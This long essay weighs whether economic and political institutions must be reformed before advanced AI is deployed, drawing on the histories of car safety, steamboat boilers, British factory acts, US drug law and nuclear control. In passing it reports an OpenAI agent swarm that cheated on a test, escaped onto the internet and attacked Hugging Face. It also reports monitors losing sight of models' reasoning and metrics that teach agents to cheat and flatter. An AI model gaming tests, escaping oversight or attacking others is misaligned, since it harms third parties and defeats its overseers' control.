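# Economic and political incentives behind AI development, and whether institutions must be reformed before AI can be deployed safely

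## What the question asks

The economic and political incentives behind artificial intelligence (AI) are the rewards and pressures that lead companies and governments to build some AI systems rather than others, and to build them quickly. The main ones are sales, investors' money, advertising income, votes and rivalry between states. These incentives arise from institutions, which are lasting rules, laws or organisations that shape what people and firms do. A school calendar is a small institution. It stays in place when head teachers and ministers change, and it leads millions of families to travel in the same weeks of summer, so hotels raise their prices. Company law, stock exchanges, elections and competition authorities are larger institutions.

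Some writers hold the reform-first view, that nobody can deploy advanced AI safely until the structures driving its development have changed. Others reply that such change takes decades and that AI development will continue in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable models, shares the underlying worry with critics of the industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubted whether humanity's social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity" to wield the power that AI is about to give them.

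### What AI can do, and who builds it

In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. The results in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) include solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. The model also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* covered another demonstration, in which the model directed more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for eight days. The agents produced a prototype operating system with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer.

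Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they compete with Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That is why he could describe a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model as very substantial.

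Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. AI systems have also begun to cause accidents. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a test, broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. Laws usually take years to pass, and even an excellent reform that takes ten years may arrive long after the systems it was meant for.

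### Three separate claims

Arguments about incentives and AI often treat three claims as one. The first is that economic and political structures influence which technologies people build. The second is that the present structures push AI towards unsafe development. The third is that those structures must therefore change before anyone deploys advanced AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones.

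Nick Couldry covers this whole chain in one paragraph of Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He starts with a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company was losing its ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. The scientist asked only for a slower pace, and gave competitiveness as the reason for not stopping. "The disease is capitalism," Couldry concludes. He argues that when such powerful computation serves profit, national competition and efficiency almost exclusively, conflict with human life is inevitable, and societies must confront it or suffer the result. His argument depends mostly on the word "inevitable". It is easy to grant that profit steers AI, but the episode at OpenAI cannot establish the much larger claim that profit must steer AI into disaster under any set of rules a market economy could adopt.

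The claim about influence concerns the direction of technology, meaning which technologies get developed, rather than how fast technology advances overall. A town that doubles its transport budget still has to choose between trams and wider roads. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives the example of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose advances in chemistry led both to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the mass production of more powerful explosives. Spending does not reliably go to the better use. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, though no well-established study has documented the supplements' benefits. Acemoglu, an economist, still thinks markets are the best place to try out new methods, but he argues that they can go wrong systematically and that governments can correct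 some of the errors without guessing which inventions will succeed.

The argument that today's incentives make AI unsafe rests mainly on two mechanisms. The first is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are not reflected in its price. Acemoglu's leading example is carbon emissions. When polluters do not pay for the damage, too much inventive effort goes into fossil-fuel technology. An AI company is in a similar position if its model helps someone break into a hospital's computers and the hospital bears the loss.

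The other mechanism is a race, in which the reward for being first is so large that each party gives up some safety for speed. *Who will put on the brakes first?* (Financial Express) gives the example of OpenAI holding back a model for six months of safety tests while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed. Every company may want a more cautious industry, but none wants to be cautious alone. Industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Politics adds to the pressure. According to *Let AI safety catch up* (The Indian Express), President Trump dismissed the danger as something that "won't happen" and stressed the American lead over China.

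This evidence shows a push towards speed, but it is less clear how strong the push is or whether anything offsets it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real", but he says companies also copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He has an obvious interest in that being true. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* offers a different diagnosis. It argues that developers train models to score well on crude measures such as user approval, engagement and completed tasks, and that the models learn to cheat and flatter as a result. It recommends simpler measures and models confined to narrower work, which would not change who owns the companies. The two diagnoses overlap, though, because approval and engagement also keep customers paying.

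### What happened with cars

The American car industry is a clear example of incentives that steered a technology towards danger but did not need to be replaced before the technology became much safer.

For decades American manufacturers made cars bigger, faster and more powerful, and supported campaigns for better roads and better drivers. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, that the industry considered safety inside the vehicle "a sales dud". Ford advertised a car for its safety features in 1956, but it sold badly, and manufacturers dropped safety from their sales pitches. In 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, wrote that the means of making vehicles safer were well known, and the lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of designing for style, cost, performance and early obsolescence rather than safety.

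Senate hearings opened in March 1965. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November and became a bestseller because General Motors hired private detectives to look for discreditable information about him. The Senate passed the motor vehicle safety bill 76 to 0, and President Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966. The law let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, and a new agency under William Haddon, a physician, administered them. Cars stayed on sale throughout. Ford and General Motors remained private companies competing for profit, but a standard that bound every maker removed much of the competitive disadvantage of spending money on safety.

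That agency's successor, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. The agency is evaluating its own standards, and they don't account for the whole improvement in safety. The death rate among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent from 1960 to 2012, and Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*, citing the agency's research, lists vehicle technology as one of four main factors. But even a heavily discounted estimate would leave a large gain, and achieving it did not require abolishing the profit motive.

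A defender of the reform-first view can fairly reply that Americans deployed the car dangerously and made it safer later. Nader counted nearly 40,000 deaths a year at the end of the 1950s. A society can absorb such losses and learn from them because crashes come one at a time. If an AI accident were large enough for people to learn the same lesson, they might have no chance to apply it. Detroit's engineers also already knew how to make cars safer, whereas AI developers do not yet know how to keep much more capable systems reliably under control. The car example therefore refutes the general rule that bad incentives require a new economic order before a technology can become safer, but whether AI requires one has to be argued from the facts about AI.

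### How deep the reform goes

One could also object, correctly, that the 1966 law was itself a reform of institutions. The word "reform" is confusing here because people use it for changes of very different depth.

A targeted rule is a law or standard that changes what the makers of one technology must do, such as a requirement to fit seat belts. A new public body is an agency, inspectorate or treaty organisation with power to test, license or stop a technology. Haddon's agency had some of that power. System reform means a wider change, in ownership, competition law, elections or relations between states. Couldry is writing about system reform. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises Amodei's proposals for an AI law, which are mostly less far-reaching. They include compulsory risk assessments, which are targeted rules, and regulators able to block the training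 or release of a dangerous model, which would require a public body with real authority.

The boundaries are not sharp. A rule may change little without inspectors to enforce it. Even a modest slowdown involves the wider order in some ways, because rival companies that agree to go slower may break competition law, and American companies will not hold back for long if Chinese ones do not. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all called for a slower pace in September 2026. But the obstacles that Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes were political: American companies disagreed with American authorities, and America disagreed with China.

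The depth of reform matters mainly because of time. The car safety law went from first hearing to signature in under eighteen months, helped by a willing president and an industry that had disgraced itself. Its first standards took effect in 1968, nine years after Moynihan and Nader had published the case for them. That reform required only a targeted rule and a new agency, and changes to ownership or to relations between great powers have no comparable timetable.

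### What "before" means

Read strictly, the claim that reform must precede deployment means no deployment until the reform is complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, takes a similar position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely. The reform it demands is quite modest, since it leaves existing AI tools alone and doesn't mention who owns the companies.

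On the other reading, each increase in capability requires a matching safeguard first. Many countries license drivers this way. A learner drives under supervision, then alone after passing a test, and needs a further test to drive a lorry. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar system of checkpoints that Amodei has floated. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

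Checkpoints help only if someone can tell where the danger starts. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not protect a driver who cannot see the edge, so the driver should stop. (After Amodei's second essay, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.) Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first. They disagree about two questions that do not concern capitalism: how visible the danger is and what other developers would do.

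Both readings face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easiest to change early, before its effects are known. A planner can easily move a street while it is only a line on a map, but by the time anyone knows where the traffic will go, moving it means knocking down houses. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now. AI is also becoming harder to change as banks, hospitals and armed forces build it into their work. Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in small steps and keep designs flexible enough to correct. This is closer to checkpoints than to a single great reform, but it assumes that the mistakes along the way are survivable.

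Combining the depths with the readings gives six different demands, and all of them fit the sentence "institutions must change before AI is safe".

| Depth of reform | No deployment until reform is complete | Each step waits for a matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted rule | No advanced model goes on sale until a testing law is in force | Each more capable model must pass tests set for its level |
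| New public body | No advanced model goes on sale until a licensing agency is at work | The agency raises the permitted level as safeguards improve |
| System reform | No advanced AI until ownership, competition or relations between states have changed | Each large step in capability waits for a political change, such as a treaty |

Much of the disagreement depends on which of these a writer has in mind. A critic who says that reform is too slow is usually objecting to the bottom-left demand in the table, while a supporter who cites the success of safety standards is defending the top-right one. The bottom-left demand would also require someone to hold back every frontier developer, in China as well as the United States, for as long as the wider reform took. An authority able to do that would itself be one of the largest institutional changes on the list, and the present institutions would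 have to create it.

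## 1800 to 1914: how steam power and factory work came under enforced rules

Governments have had to create authorities of this kind before. In 1800 neither Britain nor the United States had a national corps of inspectors to check that a machine or workplace was safe. By 1853 Britain had one for textile mills and the United States had one for steamboats. Legislators in both countries first passed rules that almost nobody enforced. This added decades to the lag, the time between a harm becoming widely known and officials enforcing a rule against it.

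### Steamboat boilers

The usual starting point is *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, a 1966 article by the historian John G. Burke. Burke argued that Americans in the early nineteenth century welcomed federal help for industry, such as patents and land grants, but resented any federal say in how people ran their businesses until boiler explosions changed their minds.

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in June 1816, on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress considered a bill in 1824, after an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York Harbor, but did not pass it. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and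 "The Democracy"*, notes that federal courts refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat on an interstate trip.

Part of the difficulty was that steamboat engineers did not know why boilers burst, whereas carmakers in the 1950s knew how to build a safer car. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that fresh water hitting hot metal flashed into steam at enormous pressure. After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate the cause of such explosions. The institute's list of experiments came to about $1,500. Its investigators watched water boil in a small glass boiler, built a larger one of iron, and deliberately blew up others in an abandoned quarry.

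*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) summarises their results, which disproved both theories. The water did not split into gases, and adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure. A slow build-up of steam could burst a boiler just as well as a sudden one. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Boilers resemble AI more closely than cars do in that the government had to pay for basic research before it could write a sensible standard. The boiler investigators, however, had the advantage of being able to contain their failures in a quarry.

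Congress acted only after another disaster, the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed at least 150 people. By July it had passed a law requiring every boiler to be inspected twice a year. A federal judge appointed the inspector, who needed no particular qualification and had no criteria to apply. The inspector's only income from the work was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner, who could take the boat to a more lenient inspector in another port. The law also made negligent crews liable to manslaughter charges, but juries disliked convicting them. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, and six of those convicted escaped all or part of the penalty. The law's requirement that crews open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped may even have set off explosions.

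By 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, was telling the Senate that the law had failed. He wanted engineers to be licensed, but otherwise preferred to rely on heavier damages and insurers' standards. Insurers, however, had stopped covering boiler explosions by 1842. A run of disasters followed in 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives a toll of more than 700 deaths in seven explosions over eight months. That looks high beside the yearly figures that Langlois and his colleagues use, which imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

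The Act that Congress passed that August required inspectors to test each boiler every year by pumping it full of water at one and a half times its working pressure. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would split or leak during the test rather than explode. The Act also capped working pressure and required two safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Nine supervising inspectors divided the country between them, wrote further rules and heard appeals. Local inspectors now drew a salary, could board a boat without notice, and could refuse or withdraw the licence of a boat, a pilot or an engineer. An owner ordered to make repairs in one district could no longer seek a more lenient decision in the next.

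The new service used its powers quickly. In March 1853, after two steamers collided in fog on the Ohio, the Cincinnati board suspended the pilots for not sounding their bells and whistles every two minutes, which a four-month-old rule required.

The official count of deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if we halve the first number to allow for this, deaths fell by about 60 percent while traffic was growing.

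Steamboats had been getting safer before the Act, so it is harder to tell how much of the fall the Act caused. Langlois and colleagues divided explosions by the distance that passengers and crews travelled. On their yearly figures, the average rate was about four-fifths lower in 1848–52 than in 1825–29, and it fell by roughly another 70 percent in the eight years after the Act. Much of the earlier improvement came from anonymous mechanics. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that kept the water flowing while the boat was stopped.

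A regression that separates steady yearly improvement from any sudden drop showed a large effect for the 1852 Act and none for the 1838 Act. When the researchers reran it as if the 1852 law dated from 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which supports the finding. Projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimated that without the Act the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On these estimates, the law mostly brought forward safety improvements that were coming anyway, though that mattered to the people on board in 1853. The projection rests on only eight years of data after the law. The researchers also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, which is plausible, but their regression does not test it.

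John Burke's account therefore needs some correction. Many people were dying under the old system, but it was not getting steadily worse. Mashaw also finds little sign that doubts about federal power held Congress back. In 1832, a House committee worried more that Congress did not know enough to specify how to build a steamboat.

Counting from the *Aetna* in 1824, the lag was about 29 years. A targeted rule finally worked when it was combined with a new public body, which the failed rule of 1838 had lacked. Steamboats remained private, and many owners came to support regulation. Some whose boats were exempt asked for inspections, and owners also backed the licensing of engineers, perhaps because it stopped rivals from saving money by hiring incompetent ones. But Mark Twain described how a pilots' association came to control who could get a licence, an early example of regulatory capture,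 in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Inspection also did not end disasters. In April 1865 the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning home from prison camps.

### Cotton mills

Work in British mills did harm more slowly, and mostly to children. Early mills needed fast streams, so owners built them in remote valleys and took pauper children from parish workhouses as apprentices. In 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester, doctors led by Thomas Percival told the Lancashire magistrates that long hours and night work were injuring the children. Sir Robert Peel, whose firm owned the mill and whose son later became prime minister, introduced the first factory law in 1802.

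The Act of 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day and required some schooling. Local magistrates were supposed to enforce it by sending unpaid visitors, usually one magistrate and one clergyman, but few kept visiting for long. Steam power meanwhile let owners build in towns, where they hired children from their parents, and the Act did not cover those children. The Act of 1819 covered them in cotton mills, barring children under nine and limiting those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. Robert Owen, a mill owner who had campaigned for it, had asked for a shorter day and paid inspectors. Parliament left both out, and owners broke the law with little risk of punishment.

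The pressure that changed this came from an unlikely alliance of Tories and workers. Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent, published a letter in October 1830 that compared the Yorkshire mills to colonial slavery. Workers formed "short-time committees" and held huge meetings to demand a ten-hour day. Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, collected testimony in 1832 about beatings, exhaustion and mangled limbs. Mill owners complained that the evidence was one-sided and obtained a royal commission, but it agreed that young children needed protection because they could not bargain for themselves.

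The Factory Act of 1833 applied to most textile mills. It limited children under thirteen to nine hours of work a day and 48 a week, and required two hours of school a day. The government appointed four inspectors for about 3,000 mills. They could enter a mill, question anyone in it, make regulations and, at first, impose fines themselves.

Four inspectors could not watch 3,000 mills, and until civil registration began in 1837 many children could not prove their age, so doctors guessed it from height and teeth. Factory returns still show children under thirteen falling from about 13 percent of cotton workers in 1835 to about 5 percent in 1838, though some of that fall came from false ages. The share rose again after Parliament in 1844 allowed children to work half the day from the age of eight and attend school for the other half. Injuries cannot be compared as they were for steamboats, because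 mill owners did not have to report accidents until the 1844 Act, which also made them fence dangerous machinery.

Later laws widened the system. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 covered women and teenagers, and since mills could hardly run without them, it shortened the day for many men too. Owners evaded it by working people in relays until Parliament fixed standard hours in 1850. Acts of 1864 and 1867 extended the rules to potteries, match factories, foundries and small workshops. By 1868 there were 35 inspectors and sub-inspectors. An Act of 1878 combined the rules for factories and workshops, and by 1901 the minimum working age was twelve.

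Some employers supported factory regulation throughout, while others opposed it. John Fielden, who steered the Ten Hours Act through the Commons, owned one of the largest cotton firms in the country. Some supporters may also have acted out of self-interest. The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, which employed more children and needed long days to make up for time lost when streams ran low. That would explain some of the support, but hardly the crowds in Yorkshire.

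The Parliament that created the inspectors was the first elected after the Reform Act of 1832, so inspection came soon after a change in the political system. But the new voters were mostly middle-class men, including mill owners, and hardly any mill workers could vote. Sadler lost at Leeds in that election. The Ten Hours Act also came twenty years before the Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns. Working-class voters and unions, which gained secure legal status only in 1871, contributed more to the wider laws of the 1870s.

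The first inspectors came 31 years after the first Act and 49 years after Percival's warning. As on the rivers, a targeted rule did little until a public body enforced it. Giving more people the vote helped to extend the rules later, but it did not have to come first.

### Who gained from the machines

Safer boilers and shorter hours do not show whether workers shared in the wealth. Friedrich Engels, writing about England in 1844, thought they had not, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and wages rose 123 percent.

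In Allen's model, capital accumulation ends the pause in wage growth without anyone having to win a political struggle. New machines raised the demand for capital, so the profit rate climbed from about 10 percent to more than 20. Capitalists saved and invested much of the profit, which gave each worker more equipment to work with. Around the middle of the century, the supply of capital caught up with demand, and wages began to keep pace with output.

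Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give a more political account in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity benefits ordinary people only when technology creates new tasks for workers and workers have enough power, through unions, votes and law, to claim a share. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) presents their main example, Britain's cotton weavers. Cotton became one of the country's largest industries, but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, and those of hand-loom weavers collapsed as power looms took over their trade. The weavers could not vote, and until 1824 the law forbade them to form unions.

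The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes the size of the pause, and the dispute turns on a price index. Labour's share of national income is

wL / pY

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y real output and p the price of what the country produces. A weaver who spends his wages on bread cares about the price of bread. A mill owner working out what the weaver costs him cares about the price of cloth. When cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, the same wage can stand still for the weaver while becoming more expensive for the owner. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's wage data but used a newer index of output prices, which Allen did not have. Labour's share then rises slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44. Profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

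Other historians think wages themselves did better. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day-labourer worked. They concluded that older estimates understate incomes during the industrial revolution. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their series. AI has revived the dispute. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine restated Allen's pattern, while *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, denied that the average worker waited fifty years for a pay rise.

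The claim that living standards grew slowly holds up against most of this, at least on the older wage series. The claim of a large transfer from workers to capitalists is much less secure. Countervailing power is also a poor explanation for wages, because on Allen's own figures real wages were growing by almost 0.9 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men had the vote or unions had secure legal standing. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is stronger for the weavers, whose trade could be wiped out even as average wages slowly rose. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* itself concedes that historians debate wages across the whole economy, while the collapse in weaving is beyond dispute.

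### Polanyi, Perez and the search for a pattern

Two well-known theories treat episodes like these as parts of a recurring sequence. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi described a "double movement". First, governments and merchants extend markets to things that nobody produces for sale, above all human labour and land. This damages people's lives, and society then protects itself with laws, unions and public services. In Polanyi's account, landowners, clergy, workers and some employers joined this reaction for their own reasons, without a shared plan.

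The factory laws were one of Polanyi's main examples of the double movement, and they fit his theory well, even in that a Tory land agent led a workers' campaign. The dates are a slight problem, because Polanyi held that Britain had a full market in labour only after the Poor Law of 1834 cut back relief for those who could work, and the factory inspectors started a year earlier. The 1852 steamboat Act fits less well, because it protected passengers from a badly made machine and many of the businesses concerned wanted it. If that also counts as society protecting itself, almost any safety law is evidence for the theory. The double movement also doesn't explain why Britain got inspectors in 1833 after refusing them in 1819.

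In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development, identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first phase, installation, investors pour money into the new technology with little restraint, inequality grows, and a bubble forms. After the crash, governments rebuild the rules, and in the second phase, deployment, the technology spreads through the economy and more people benefit. On this view, institutional reform comes in the middle of a revolution, after the technology is already in wide use and usually after a financial crisis has discredited the people in charge.

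Perez places the turning point of the second revolution, the age of steam and railways, around 1848 to 1850. The steamboat law of 1852 roughly fits that timing, but Congress acted because boats were exploding, and the feeble law of 1838 had also followed a financial crash, the American panic of 1837. Factory inspection began in 1833, near the start of installation. The Ten Hours Act became law in June 1847, a few months before that year's financial crisis reached its worst. Perez might answer that she is explaining whole systems of finance and welfare, such as those built after the crash of 1929, rather than single safety laws. In that case, her sequence is of little use for predicting when a particular danger will come under control.

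Both theories also rest on very few cases, and each case was described after its outcome was known. Five revolutions are too few to establish a pattern with much confidence, especially when the theorist can also decide where each phase begins and ends. A real test would be to name the phase in advance and predict what legislators do next.

Steamboats and cotton mills are similarly biased examples, since people remember them partly because inspectors eventually came. American boilers on land are a useful check because they used the same technology in the same economy and outnumbered boilers afloat by hundreds to one. In 1869, seventeen years after the steamboat law, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called inspection on land so inefficient as almost to amount to nothing. The most likely reason for the difference is that a factory boiler killed a few workers at a time, while a steamboat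 could kill a hundred passengers in front of a crowded waterfront. The *Moselle* explosion was what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that moves an issue up the political agenda, and boilers on land seldom caused one.

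## 1906 to 1990: medicines, nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the ozone layer

Steamboats and cotton mills were in wide use for decades before inspections began. In the twentieth century, Congress likewise passed drug laws after people had died. But diplomats tried to put atomic energy under international control when only one country had a bomb, and biologists restricted genetic engineering before any company had a product to sell. Rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer came after the chemicals were widely used, but before the worst of the expected damage.

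### Medicines

Between 1879 and 1906, members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs, according to *Part I*, an official history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the early pressure came from business. Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes how reputable food companies feared losing customers to cheats, some of whom sold a mixture of apple scraps, glucose, dye and timothy seeds as strawberry jam. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, brought these companies together with doctors, women's clubs and state officials, but whiskey blenders and makers of patent medicines still blocked legislation. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's meat-packing plants. Meat sales fell by half, and during the uproar President Theodore Roosevelt insisted that the House vote on food and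 drugs as well as meat.

The 1906 Act mainly regulated labels. A manufacturer had to state whether a medicine contained any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine, but did not have to show that it was safe. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about cures. Congress amended it the next year to cover them, but only if prosecutors could prove that the seller meant to defraud. By the 1930s the FDA could fill an exhibition with legal products that were harmful or useless. FDA's *Part II* lists a worthless diabetes remedy, an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly.

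By 1937, a bill to replace the Act had been stuck in Congress for four years. That year the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. In September and October the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the authority to seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

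Congress passed the new law in June 1938. A manufacturer now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was poor. The company seeking approval had already sent samples to 1,200 American doctors, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to birth defects in 17 American children. The contrast with Europe, where thalidomide was sold, is strong evidence for testing before sale, though the American outcome also depended on one official's stubbornness.

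Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising. After the thalidomide story broke, he added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed the bill unanimously in October 1962. No new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval, and its maker had to prove in controlled studies that it worked. The final law left out Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents to competitors, which would have changed the structure of the industry. West Germany and Britain also tightened their drug laws after thalidomide, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, and proof before sale became the normal rule in rich countries. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by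 more than half after 1962, though the decline had started earlier.

### Why disasters sometimes produce laws

Scholars often describe regulation as a response to tragedy, as Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. They contrast this view with the theory of regulatory capture. But people still have to write a law after a tragedy, and in many cases they don't.

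The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain the difference in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three more or less independent streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when the three can come together. Someone who has promoted a proposal for years, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, can then attach it to the problem everybody is talking about. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 paper, which described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

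Kefauver fits this description closely. He already had a bill that grew out of his complaint about prices and faced a hostile industry, and he could adapt it to address the different problem that thalidomide raised. The reformers of 1937 also had a draft ready. This timing matters because attention shifts quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that people may need to prepare solutions before anyone is interested, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

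Kingdon's framework is less useful for prediction. It seems that almost any law could be described afterwards as three streams meeting. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that explicitly applied the framework. They also report a common criticism that researchers define the same terms differently.

Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory easier to test. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The event is only "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will change anything. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in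 Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract just as much attention but seldom change the law, because opposing groups fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. A single event is usually not enough, and policy windows tend to open after several events have revealed the same weakness.

The poisoned elixir meets every part of Birkland's definition. Thalidomide meets it less well because the birth defects accumulated over years in other countries, but most Americans heard about them all at once in the summer of 1962. The definition also helps explain why slow poisons, which harm many people a little at a time, can go so long without effective rules.

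### Nuclear energy

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 was as large a focusing event as any in history. Only the United States had the bomb, so governments had an unusual chance to agree on rules before other countries built one.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. This was full system reform, because it would have taken a central part of military power away from national governments.

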